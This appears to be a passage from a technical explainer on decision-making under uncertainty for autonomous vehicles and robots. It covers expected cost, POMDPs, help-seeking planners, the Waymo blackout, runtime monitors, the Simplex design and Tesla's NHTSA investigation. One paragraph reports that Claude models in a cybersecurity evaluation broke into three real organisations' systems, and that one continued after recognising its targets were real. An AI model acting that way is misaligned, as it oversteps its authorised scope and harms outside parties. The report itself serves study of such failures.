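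With only ten trials, whether the vehicle should cross depends on the decision rule. The usual rule minimises expected cost using a single probability. The plain 7-in-10 rate gives a 1.6% chance of a box and the Beta distribution gives 1.8%, so the vehicle crosses either way. But the margin is thin. Under the Beta distribution, there is about a 38% chance that the camera's true detection rate is below the break-even rate of 63%. A miss in an eleventh trial would raise the chance of a box to 2.1%, and the vehicle would have to stop.

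A second rule compares the largest loss each action could cause across the range. Crossing could lose 1.75 units and stopping loses 1, so the vehicle stops. This protects people if the camera is worse than the trials suggested, but it also makes the vehicle stop on every dusty approach. The result also depends on how wide a range the engineers choose. Another cautious rule compares regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available. Crossing could be up to 0.75 units worse than stopping, and stopping could be up to 0.8 units worse than crossing, so this rule narrowly favours crossing. Engineers who are told to be cautious therefore still have to choose between these rules.

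The third option is to look for more evidence before choosing, and the vehicle has a radar.

### What a radar check is worth

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice now, minus the average loss from the best choice after a new reading. Suppose the camera has reported "clear" in dust and the two sensors' errors are independent.

- The radar also reports "clear" 88.7% of the time. The chance of a box falls to about 0.2%, and the vehicle crosses at an expected cost of 0.09 units.
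- The radar reports a box the other 11.3% of the time. The chance of a box rises to 13%, and the vehicle stops at a cost of 1 unit.

The average loss is 0.887 × 0.09 + 0.113 × 1, or about 0.19 units, compared with 0.82 without the radar. The reading is therefore worth taking if it adds less than about 0.6 units of loss, for example in lost time. If the radar misses 30% of the boxes that the camera misses, the average loss is about 0.36 units, so the check still reduces it by nearly half a unit.

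Using the radar also makes the rules lead to the same decision. If the errors are independent, a "clear" report from the radar lowers the chance of a box to 0.4% or less for every detection rate in the ten-trial range, while a "box" report raises it to at least 3%.

In clear air the same radar reading has no value, because a reading has value only if it could change what the vehicle does. After the camera reports "clear", the chance of a box is 0.1%, and a "box" report from the radar would raise it only to about 1%. That is still below the threshold, so the vehicle would cross whatever the radar reported.

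### Planning over belief states

The radar calculation covers only the next reading. A vehicle that can take more readings, creep forward or take another route needs a plan for what to do after each possible reading. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each reading in each state, and the losses. A discount factor, γ, can make later losses count for less.

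Because the vehicle cannot observe the state directly, it plans using its belief state. The lowest expected cost from a belief state b is:

V(b) = min over actions a of [C(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

Here C is the immediate expected cost, o is a possible reading, and b′ is the belief state after that reading. If a radar reading has a cost of 0.1 units, the planner at the crossing compares expected costs of 0.82 for crossing, 1 for stopping, and 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29 for taking the reading first. The planner needs no separate rule for gathering evidence, because the formula already includes the benefit of making a better choice afterward.

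The solution is a set of thresholds on the belief state. If a single radar reading carried no penalty, it would help only when the chance of a box was between about 0.2% and 15.5%. Below that range the vehicle would cross, and above it the vehicle would stop, whatever the radar reported.

Asking a person for help can be one of the actions an autonomous system chooses from. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) models a robot that chooses at each step between exploring by itself and requesting help. The hidden state includes the robot's situation, the operator's expertise, and whether help is likely to improve progress. The robot learns to estimate the outcome with and without help, so that it asks when help would make a difference. If it asked whenever it was uncertain, it would also interrupt people who couldn't help.

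Exact planning is rarely practical. With three actions and two possible readings at each step, there are about 60 million sequences over ten steps, so real planners sample some of them or simplify the problem. They also will not take a reading to check for a hazard that is missing from their model, such as a pool of oil.

### Rare disasters

A machine that minimises expected loss treats a 1-in-50 chance of losing 50 units the same as a certain loss of 1 unit. Many people would want it to be more careful, and there are two common ways to make it so.

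A chance constraint sets a maximum probability for a bad event. With a limit of 1% per approach, the vehicle must not cross on the camera's report alone, however low the average loss from crossing. A tail-risk measure describes the losses in the worst outcomes. The most common, conditional value at risk, is the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. If the chance of a collision is 1.6%, collisions make up about a third of those worst cases, and the average loss across the worst 5% is about 16 units.

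| Rule, in dust | Camera reports "clear" | Camera and radar both report "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.82 units: cross | 0.09 units: cross |
| Highest expected cost over the range | 1.75 units: stop | 0.2 units: cross |
| Collision limit of 1% | 1.6%: stop | 0.2%: cross |
| Average cost in the worst 5% | 16 units: stop | 1.8 units: stop |

The last rule lowers the stopping threshold from 2% to 0.1%, so the vehicle stops even after two "clear" reports.

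The rules differ most for an event that is very unlikely and very costly. Suppose that on 1 approach in 10,000, crossing would cause an accident costing 5,000 units. The expected cost is 0.5 units, so the vehicle crosses under the expected-cost rule. It also crosses under the 1% limit, and would even if the accident cost 5 million units, because a chance constraint limits only the probability of an event, not its cost. The average cost over the worst 5% of cases is 10 units, so the vehicle stops under the tail-risk rule. A related measure, value at risk, is the cost that 95% of cases do not exceed. It is zero here, so it does not reflect the accident.

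A chance constraint must also state the period it covers. A limit of 1% per approach permits a total risk of about 40% over 50 independent approaches. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.02% per approach, and even two "clear" reports do not bring the risk that low.

### Whether an uncertainty estimate improves decisions

These calculations assume that the software uses its uncertainty estimates sensibly. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system makes better decisions when given an uncertainty estimate. They argue that such an estimate is meaningful only in relation to the software that acts on it.

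One of the study's two test systems was a driving program that predicts where another vehicle will go and then plans a path. The study compared two measures of uncertainty about the prediction: the spread around the most likely path, and doubt about which of several paths the vehicle will take. It also compared two responses to high uncertainty. In one, the planner keeps further from the other vehicle. In the other, it relies less on the prediction and prioritizes staying in its lane.

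The costs below are in hundredths of a unit, relative to those of a program that knew what the other vehicle would do. Lower is better. The safety cost depends only on the closest distance to other vehicles, while the overall cost also includes progress, lane position and smoothness.

| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Overall cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
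| Keeps further away | Spread around likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Keeps further away | Doubt about which path | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Stays in lane | Spread around likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Stays in lane | Doubt about which path | −0.19 | 8.28 |

The safest design had the worst overall driving cost. Both lane-keeping planners improved the overall cost but came closer to other vehicles. Only one of the four designs beat the original planner on both safety and overall cost, and with a different uncertainty measure it drove worse overall than if it had ignored uncertainty.

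The other system warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and a tracker decides whether the object is real. The simplest tracker to use the scores treated each one as accurate, and it missed more objects than a tracker that ignored the scores (a miss rate of 0.286 against 0.217). A tracker that compared recent scores with past data missed slightly fewer, at 0.204, but raised more false alarms. It was also much less sensitive than the simplest tracker to errors in the detector's calibration. Good decision software can therefore partly make up for a badly calibrated detector.

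When the researchers made the images brighter or darker, however, the tracker that ignored the scores kept its miss rate acceptable over the widest range of changes. They suggest that if the detector fails, a tracker may have little chance to recover, whether or not it uses the scores. Their analysis treats each decision separately, so it does not cover a vehicle whose choices affect what it sees next.

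### Judging competence before accepting a task

A vehicle can also assess, before it sets out, whether it can do a particular task well enough in the conditions it expects. A system's own assessment of this kind is called machine self-confidence. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, explain that people who delegate a task need to know whether the machine can do it within their goals and limits, more than exactly how it will do it. They class reports of self-confidence as "algorithmic assurances", which are programmed features designed to calibrate a user's trust, which may mean lowering it.

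Outcome assessment is the part of self-confidence that concerns results. The system simulates the task many times using its current model and plan, then compares the results with a standard set by the user. Suppose the supervisor wants 50 approaches in dust during a shift, with at least a 90% chance of no collision. If the vehicle crosses whenever the camera reports "clear", it hits a box on 1.5% of approaches, so the chance of no collision during the shift is 0.985^50, or 47%. If it crosses only when both the camera and the radar report "clear", and their errors are independent, the chance is 93%. The vehicle should therefore accept the task if its radar is working and refuse it otherwise.

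A more detailed assessment would also consider how far the results fall short, because a collision is a worse failure than a late delivery.

The simulation's accuracy depends on its model. Across the camera detection rates consistent with the ten trials, the 93% estimate ranges from 85% to 98%, so it is unclear whether the vehicle meets the 90% standard. A full assessment must therefore also consider whether the model fits the conditions, whether the system has interpreted the task correctly, whether its planner has found a good plan, and how well it has done similar tasks before.

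### Planners that ask for help

A robot may also be unsure what its user wants, because spoken or written instructions can be ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask its user what they meant.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold the researchers set from 400 labelled examples. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. If both bowls remain, it asks the person to choose. For tasks with several steps, the researchers set the threshold using the lowest score the model gave to a correct step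 in each example sequence, so the method's statistical guarantee of keeping a correct option covers the whole task.

In a test with a robot arm that sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials when it could ask for help, and in 38% when it never asked. When it could ask, it did so at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler way of choosing the options had a similar success rate but asked at 72% of steps. In another comparison, without a physical robot, the researchers switched to a language model biased towards particular answer letters. The method still met its target but needed to ask for help more often.

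The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the language model is given a correct description of the scene. For a robot with poor sensor data, the last assumption matters most. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the model may rate only one option as sensible, and the robot will go ahead without asking.

Much of the later work aims to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model itself to produce smaller sets. During training they penalise wrong options that score above the threshold, but only when the correct option is already in the set, so the model first learns to include the correct option and then to exclude wrong ones. They recalibrate after training to keep the guarantee, and report fewer requests for help than with earlier training methods.

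Asking for help less often is an improvement only if the success rate stays high. *AmbiK* (2025) tested three methods on KnowNo's own dataset with a target of 80%. KnowNo asked for help in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%. LAP and LofreeCP asked in only 31% and 27% of cases, but succeeded in just 17% and 14%.

*ENCP* (2026) shows the trade-off for a simulated agent that follows directions through buildings. The agent asks when its set of possible moves is larger than a chosen limit.

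| Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first few requests bring the most benefit. More than doubling the ask rate, from 32.3% to 68.7%, adds under 8 points. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake, and the researchers tried different limits after seeing the test data.

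Other work bases the threshold for asking on different measures. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. It sets the threshold by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, since a doubtful early move can change everything that follows. According to a survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), some planners now separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous instruction from uncertainty caused by a difficult task. A user can resolve the ambiguity with one answer but may not be able to make a difficult task easier.

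A system will not ask about something it wrongly takes for granted, whatever threshold is set for asking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into the systems of three real organisations because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. One model continued even after recognising that its targets were real, while the newest model stopped.

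### The San Francisco blackout

Tests of systems that ask for help usually assume that a helper is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, so some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

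Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests began to rise well above their usual level, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor messaged the company's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

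The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also states that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area.

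Waymo had about 70 people available at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car. CBS also blames lost mobile connections, which Waymo's filing does not mention as a cause.

The average rate of help requests is a poor guide to how many supervisors a fleet needs, because requests with a shared cause arrive together. Suppose a warehouse has 20 vehicles, each with a 2% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and one supervisor who can answer two requests a minute. If the vehicles ask independently, three or more will ask in the same minute less than 1% of the time, so the supervisor will rarely fall behind. If instead a cloud of dust makes all 20 ask at once every 50 minutes, the average is still 0.4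 requests a minute, but the last vehicle waits ten minutes.

Experts disagreed about what went wrong. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called it an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed human confirmation. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support. But Waymo has not published how many involved a remote worker, or how often a worker told a car to wait, so it is hard to judge what the confirmations prevented.

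Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Marking an area gives every car there the same information and reduces the need to ask. A warehouse supervisor could similarly answer one question about dust at the crossing for all 20 vehicles.

Stopped cars can also get in each other's way. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and notes that remote workers may have to free them in a particular order. A stop then does more harm than it would with one vehicle alone. If a blocked aisle raised the harm from a stop at the crossing from 1 unit to 5, the threshold for stopping would rise from 2% to 10%. A vehicle that still used the 2% threshold would stop too readily.

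## Detecting degraded inputs and falling back safely

So far the warehouse vehicle has had correct information about whether the air at the crossing is dusty. If it treats dusty air as clear, it estimates the chance of a box after a "clear" report at 0.1% instead of 1.6%, and so does not use its radar. A monitor is a separate check that runs during operation and looks for inputs or behaviour the system cannot handle. A fallback is a simpler, safer behaviour that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm.

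To detect degraded inputs, engineers list what can degrade each one, choose a monitor for each cause, and set the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. They then define the fallback and test switching to it.

### Listing the causes

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes grouping the factors that affect perception into Self, Environment and Target. Self is the machine and its sensors, Target is whatever the machine is trying to perceive, and Environment is everything else, such as weather, lights and other objects.

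Engineers first draw a tree that lists possible sources of trouble under three headings, Self, Environment and Target. A second tree traces how these sources combine to affect a task. For example, sunlight (Environment) shining into a camera (Self) causes glare, which saturates the image and hides other vehicles (Target). The camera is not faulty, so a list of broken parts would not include this problem.

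The trees feed a Perceptual Factor Model, which estimates how well the system will do the task in given conditions. The camera's separate detection rates for clear air and dust are a crude version of this model. A fuller one would give a detection rate for each density of dust and each kind of box. Since the vehicle doesn't know whether a box is there, it would have to run the model on a hypothetical box, such as a grey carton, to estimate whether the camera would detect it in the current conditions.

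Williams does not test the framework in experiments, and its trees contain only causes that someone thought of. He suggests combining it with failure modes and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow.

### Choosing the monitors

A sensor health check tests whether a device is working. Software can check that each image has a recent timestamp, that the camera's voltage is normal, and that successive images differ. Random noise makes a live camera's images differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact repeat suggests the feed has frozen. These checks seldom raise false alarms, but a working camera passes all of them even when thick dust obscures its view.

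To detect the dust itself, staff could paint a striped marker on the wall beyond the crossing. The stripes' expected position in the image is known, so the vehicle can measure how much contrast they have lost.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with physical limits, with a prediction or with another sensor. Counting how often the vehicle's camera and radar disagree would be a slow way to detect dust. They disagree on 11.6% of approaches in clear air, mostly because of the radar's false alarms, and on about 15% in dust, if their errors are independent. A test that detected this difference 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of reporting dust in clear air, would need more than 800 approaches, whereas the striped marker could reveal the dust within seconds.

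Some monitors look for inputs unlike those the network was trained on, without needing to know what is wrong with them. A common method measures how far an image's features lie from those of familiar images. Suppose clear-air images have an average brightness of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and an average sharpness of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A new image has a brightness of 120 and a sharpness of 20. Its squared distance from the average is:

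((120 − 100) ÷ 20)² + ((20 − 50) ÷ 10)² = 1 + 9 = 10

If the two features are independent and normally distributed, 98% of clear-air images score below 7.8, so the monitor raises an alarm for scores above that. Practical versions often use hundreds of features from inside the network and account for correlations between them.

Engineers can set the false-alarm rate of a monitor that flags unfamiliar images using familiar images alone. They cannot determine its detection rate this way, because that rate depends on which unfamiliar conditions occur. A harmless change, such as a new poster on the warehouse wall, could also trigger the alarm, while thin dust that hides a grey carton might barely change the image features the monitor checks.

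Ouattara and colleagues' pixel check showed that results from simple images may not carry over to real scenes. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check, because it can stay high even when accuracy falls sharply.

Other monitors check the system's behaviour. They are useful for a learned policy, a program that has learned from examples or trial and error which action to take in each situation. A monitor can enforce a speed limit, check that plans made half a second apart largely agree, or raise an alarm when the robot has made no progress for 30 seconds. These checks can catch problems whose causes nobody listed in advance, but often only after the policy has started to behave badly. They would also miss the most dangerous error at the crossing, which is failing to detect a box, because the vehicle would drive towards the box as smoothly as it would across an empty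 floor.

| Part of SET | Cause at the crossing | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Camera feed freezes | Check for identical images | Ignore the camera and use the radar |
| Environment | Dust | Contrast of the striped marker | Take a radar reading before crossing |
| Environment | Shelf hides a corner | Map of the floor the sensors can see | Creep forward until the corner is visible |
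| Target | Flattened grey carton | None that is reliable | Approach slowly every time |

### When most alarms are false

Suppose inputs are degraded in 1% of approaches, and a monitor catches 95% of those cases but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 approaches, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 with degraded inputs and raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about one in three, are correct.

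The monitor is still useful because an alarm raises the chance of degraded inputs from 1% to 32%, and silence lowers it to about 0.05%. But most alarms are false, so an alarm alone does not justify a stop. If dust is the only cause of degradation and the camera reports "clear", the chance of a box after an alarm is about 0.6%, which is below the 2% threshold for stopping. The vehicle should take a radar reading instead, because a "box" report from the radar would raise the chance to about 5%.

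Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more dust. The best setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a radar reading costs 0.1 units and the camera has reported "clear". In dust, the reading saves about 0.53 units on average after paying for itself. In clear air, it wastes about 0.15 units, because the vehicle pays for the reading and then sometimes stops for a false radar report. If the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in clear and dusty air, moving the threshold gives these results per 10,000 approaches:

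| False-alarm rate | Dust caught | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1,089 | 9% | −96 units |
| 2% | 95% | 293 | 32% | 21 units |
| 0.5% | 87% | 136 | 64% | 39 units |
| 0.1% | 73% | 83 | 88% | 37 units |

The most sensitive setting does more harm than having no monitor. The 0.5% setting saves nearly twice as much as the original, although it misses 13 cases of dust instead of 5. If collisions cost more, a more sensitive setting would be better.

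False alarms do more harm when a person has to review each one. Suppose 20 vehicles each make 50 approaches in a shift and send every alarm from the original monitor to one supervisor. The supervisor receives about 29 alarms, of which about 20 are false. At two minutes each, the false alarms take up 40 minutes. If the supervisor starts dismissing half of all alarms without looking, the share of degraded inputs that anyone acts on falls from 95% to about 48%, even though the monitor works as well as before.

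The 1% base rate is only an average. In a dusty hour when 30% of approaches have degraded inputs, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A supervisor therefore has good reason to take an alarm more seriously when other vehicles nearby have raised one.

Another remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors are independent, this cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.04% and still catches 90% of degraded inputs, so about 96% of the double alarms are right. It helps much less if a lasting cause, such as a shadow across the marker, triggers both false alarms. The vehicle also keeps moving while it waits for the second alarm.

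### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s for systems whose best controller is too complex to check fully. It pairs that controller with a simple one that engineers can check. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to the simple one before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the simple controller can still keep it safe.

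Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, the simple controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the decision module runs every half-second. Before letting the complex controller continue, the module has to confirm that the vehicle could still stop short of the crossing if it switched at the next check. The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + error in measured distance

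With a distance error of up to 10 centimetres, the vehicle needs 1 + 2 + 0.1 = 3.1 metres to guarantee a stop. If it is closer than that and nothing has shown the crossing to be clear, the switch comes too late.

A vehicle needs more room to stop when its monitor is slow. If the dust monitor takes 1.5 seconds to raise an alarm, the vehicle travels 3 metres before the alarm and needs 5.1 metres in total to stop. Waiting for a second alarm would increase the total to 8.1 metres. If dust drifts in when the vehicle is 4 metres from the crossing, the vehicle cannot stop in time even if it responds to the first alarm. It could stop in time at 1.6 metres per second or less, so approaching slowly is a sensible precaution where visibility can change suddenly.

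The recoverable region also depends on what information the system has. If the decision module relies on the camera and the camera misses a box, the module treats the crossing as empty and never switches to the simple controller. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the stop the default. The simple controller then brakes at 3.1 metres unless the vehicle has recent evidence that its sensors are working and the crossing is clear, so a dead sensor or a lost message leads to a stop.

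The monitor must not share the fault it is meant to catch. In dust, the camera misses 30% of boxes. If the monitor independently fails to flag 5% of dusty approaches, both fail on 1.5% of dusty approaches with a box. If the monitor fails only when the camera does, perhaps because the same plume of dust affects both, they both fail on 5%. A language model reviewing its own work may likewise overlook its mistakes, as in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tests.

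A fallback can have the same fault as the system it backs up. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, carried a backup navigation unit that ran the same software as the main one. Both units shut down because of the same error, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

To test the switch, engineers have to create faults deliberately. At the crossing, they could blow dust in front of the camera, replay a frozen image and cover part of the lens, with the vehicle at different speeds and distances. For each trial they would record when the fault began, when the alarm came, when the brakes responded and how much room was left. If the monitor catches 95% of faults but the vehicle stops in time after only 80% of those alarms, the system handles 76% of faults successfully. Engineers would need 59 successes in a row to claim, with 95% confidence, that it works at least 95% of the time.

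The tests should also cover the return to normal operation. If the dust is close to the alarm level, the vehicle could keep switching between controllers. A common solution is to resume the complex controller only after the dust has stayed well below that level for some time.

### Tesla's degradation detector

The US road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns a monitor of this kind. The software is meant to warn the driver, who is the fallback, when the cameras' view is poor.

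NHTSA opened the current stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002, on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preceding NHTSA evaluation. These are the vehicles equipped with FSD, and most of them have presumably never crashed in poor visibility.

In nine crashes, the warning allegedly came late or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in poor visibility, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

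Reports differ on how many people were hurt. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, gives one fatal crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's table lists one fatal incident, one death, two injury incidents and only one injury. The table's figures would be consistent if NHTSA also counted the fatal crash as an injury incident, which would mean that one person died and one was injured, in separate crashes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) also gives one death and one injury.

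The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated detector, although in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Crash reports cannot show how often the detector works. Investigators looked at these cases because something had gone wrong, and some crashes would still happen without a warning even if the detector caught 95% of degraded views. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and for the threshold that separates them. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to disengage.

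A driver's delay in responding to an alert matters a great deal at motorway speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, its driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 75 metres before the driver responds and another 75 while braking, so a warning less than 150 metres from a stationary obstacle comes too late for the car to stop before hitting it.

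The letter also covers the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. A quieter alert might be reasonable if most alarms were false, but a driver could also miss it more easily.

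NHTSA also questions whether Tesla's publicity prepared drivers to take over. In its letter, the agency lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply, but on 6 August NHTSA gave it more time for some of the answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation. NHTSA has announced no defect finding or recall from that investigation. An engineering analysis can end in either a recall or a closed case.

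### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Elon Musk's best argument for removing radar from Tesla's cars is that a poor extra sensor can make the combined system worse. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. He has also often argued that people drive using their eyes.

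Adding radar can do harm, as the crossing example shows. Suppose the vehicle stops whenever either sensor reports a box, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Air | Camera alone: expected loss | Camera or radar: expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.12 units | 0.17 units |
| Dust | 0.83 units | 0.26 units |

In clear air, the radar's false alarms cause more loss through needless stops than the radar prevents by avoiding collisions. In dust, adding the radar cuts the expected loss by more than two-thirds. These figures are invented and don't describe Tesla's sensors, but they show that a result from good visibility may not hold in fog or dust.

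The loss in clear air also comes from the rule for combining the sensors. A vehicle that could detect clear air could ignore the radar and lose only the price of the hardware. Musk's argument is therefore strongest where software cannot determine when each sensor is reliable. Carmakers face that problem because radar can return echoes from harmless objects such as overhead signs, and braking for them can also cause crashes.

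Electrek editor Fred Lambert replied to Musk that high-definition radars already existed, and says Musk did not respond to that point. He also reports that Tesla engineers had warned that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Human drivers can slow down or pull over in thick fog, and they still crash. To match them, a car would have to recognise when it can't see, and NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to do this.

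NHTSA wrote that an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the test records and messages behind it. Lambert expects the document to show that radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but he has seen only the title.

Tesla has responded by improving its cameras and software. In April 2025 it said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminated the loss of performance in glare. Even if that is right, it might not help much in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the version it began releasing to early testers in November handles speed better in bad weather. But driving at a better speed in fog is a different ability from detecting that the cameras no longer provide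 usable images.

Radar could help detect degraded cameras as well as obstacles. Comparing the two sensors was a slow way to detect dust at the crossing, because each approach to the crossing gave only one pair of reports. But a car following another on a motorway gets many readings every second. If its radar kept tracking the car ahead after the cameras lost it, the mismatch would be a sign of trouble that did not depend on the cameras' own view.

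## Computing a safety probability before deployment

A monitor and a fallback reduce the chance that a missed box leads to a collision, but the warehouse still has to decide whether to put the vehicle into service. Engineers can estimate the chance of a collision before deployment by building a mathematical model of the camera, the control software and the vehicle's motion. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the modelled vehicle hits a box. The camera and its neural network are the hardest parts to model because nobody can write down every image the camera might produce, so engineers usually represent both by their measured error rates.

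### From missed frames to a collision

So far, the camera has made one report per approach. Suppose instead that it takes an image, or frame, every half-second. As before, the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and needs 3.1 metres to stop. A box comes into view 7.1 metres away, so the camera has five chances to find it, at 7.1, 6.1, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.1 metres. The vehicle brakes as soon as the camera finds a box in any frame, and collides with the box if the camera misses it in all five.

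If each of the ten dust trials used a single frame, the camera misses a box in about 30% of frames. If errors are independent between frames, the camera misses the same box in all five frames 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. But the ten trials are also consistent with a miss rate of 65%, which would raise that probability to 0.65⁵, or about 12%, and make a collision with a box almost 50 times as likely. If a box missed in one frame is missed in all five, the probability is 30% even at the lower miss rate.

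| Assumption about the frames | Box missed in all five | Collision in a shift of 50 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% missed | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| Independent, 65% missed | 12% | 25% |
| Fail together, 30% missed | 30% | 53% |

A single best estimate of the miss rate is also misleading here. It gives a 0.24% chance of missing all five, but averaging over the Beta distribution from the ten trials gives 1.3%, more than five times as high. The average is higher because each possible miss rate is raised to the fifth power, which makes the high rates count for much more.

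The safety probability also depends on the rest of the vehicle. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle would need only 1.1 metres to stop, and the camera would get 13 frames. If the camera misses the box in 65% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in every frame would fall from 12% to 0.4%. If the misses happen together, slowing down would leave that chance at 30%.

Engineers must also define what counts as a failure. They might require the vehicle to cross within a minute as well as avoid hitting a box, since a vehicle that never moved would never hit one. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a vehicle that checks five frames and stops for any alarm will stop at about 23% of clear crossings.

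### Testing whether the frames are independent

The same plume of dust could hide a box from several frames in a row. Engineers can check for this by comparing how often the camera misses a box in the frame after a miss and in the frame after a detection. If the frames were independent, both rates would be about 30%. If 90% of misses were followed by another miss, the chance of missing the box in all five frames would be 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20%.

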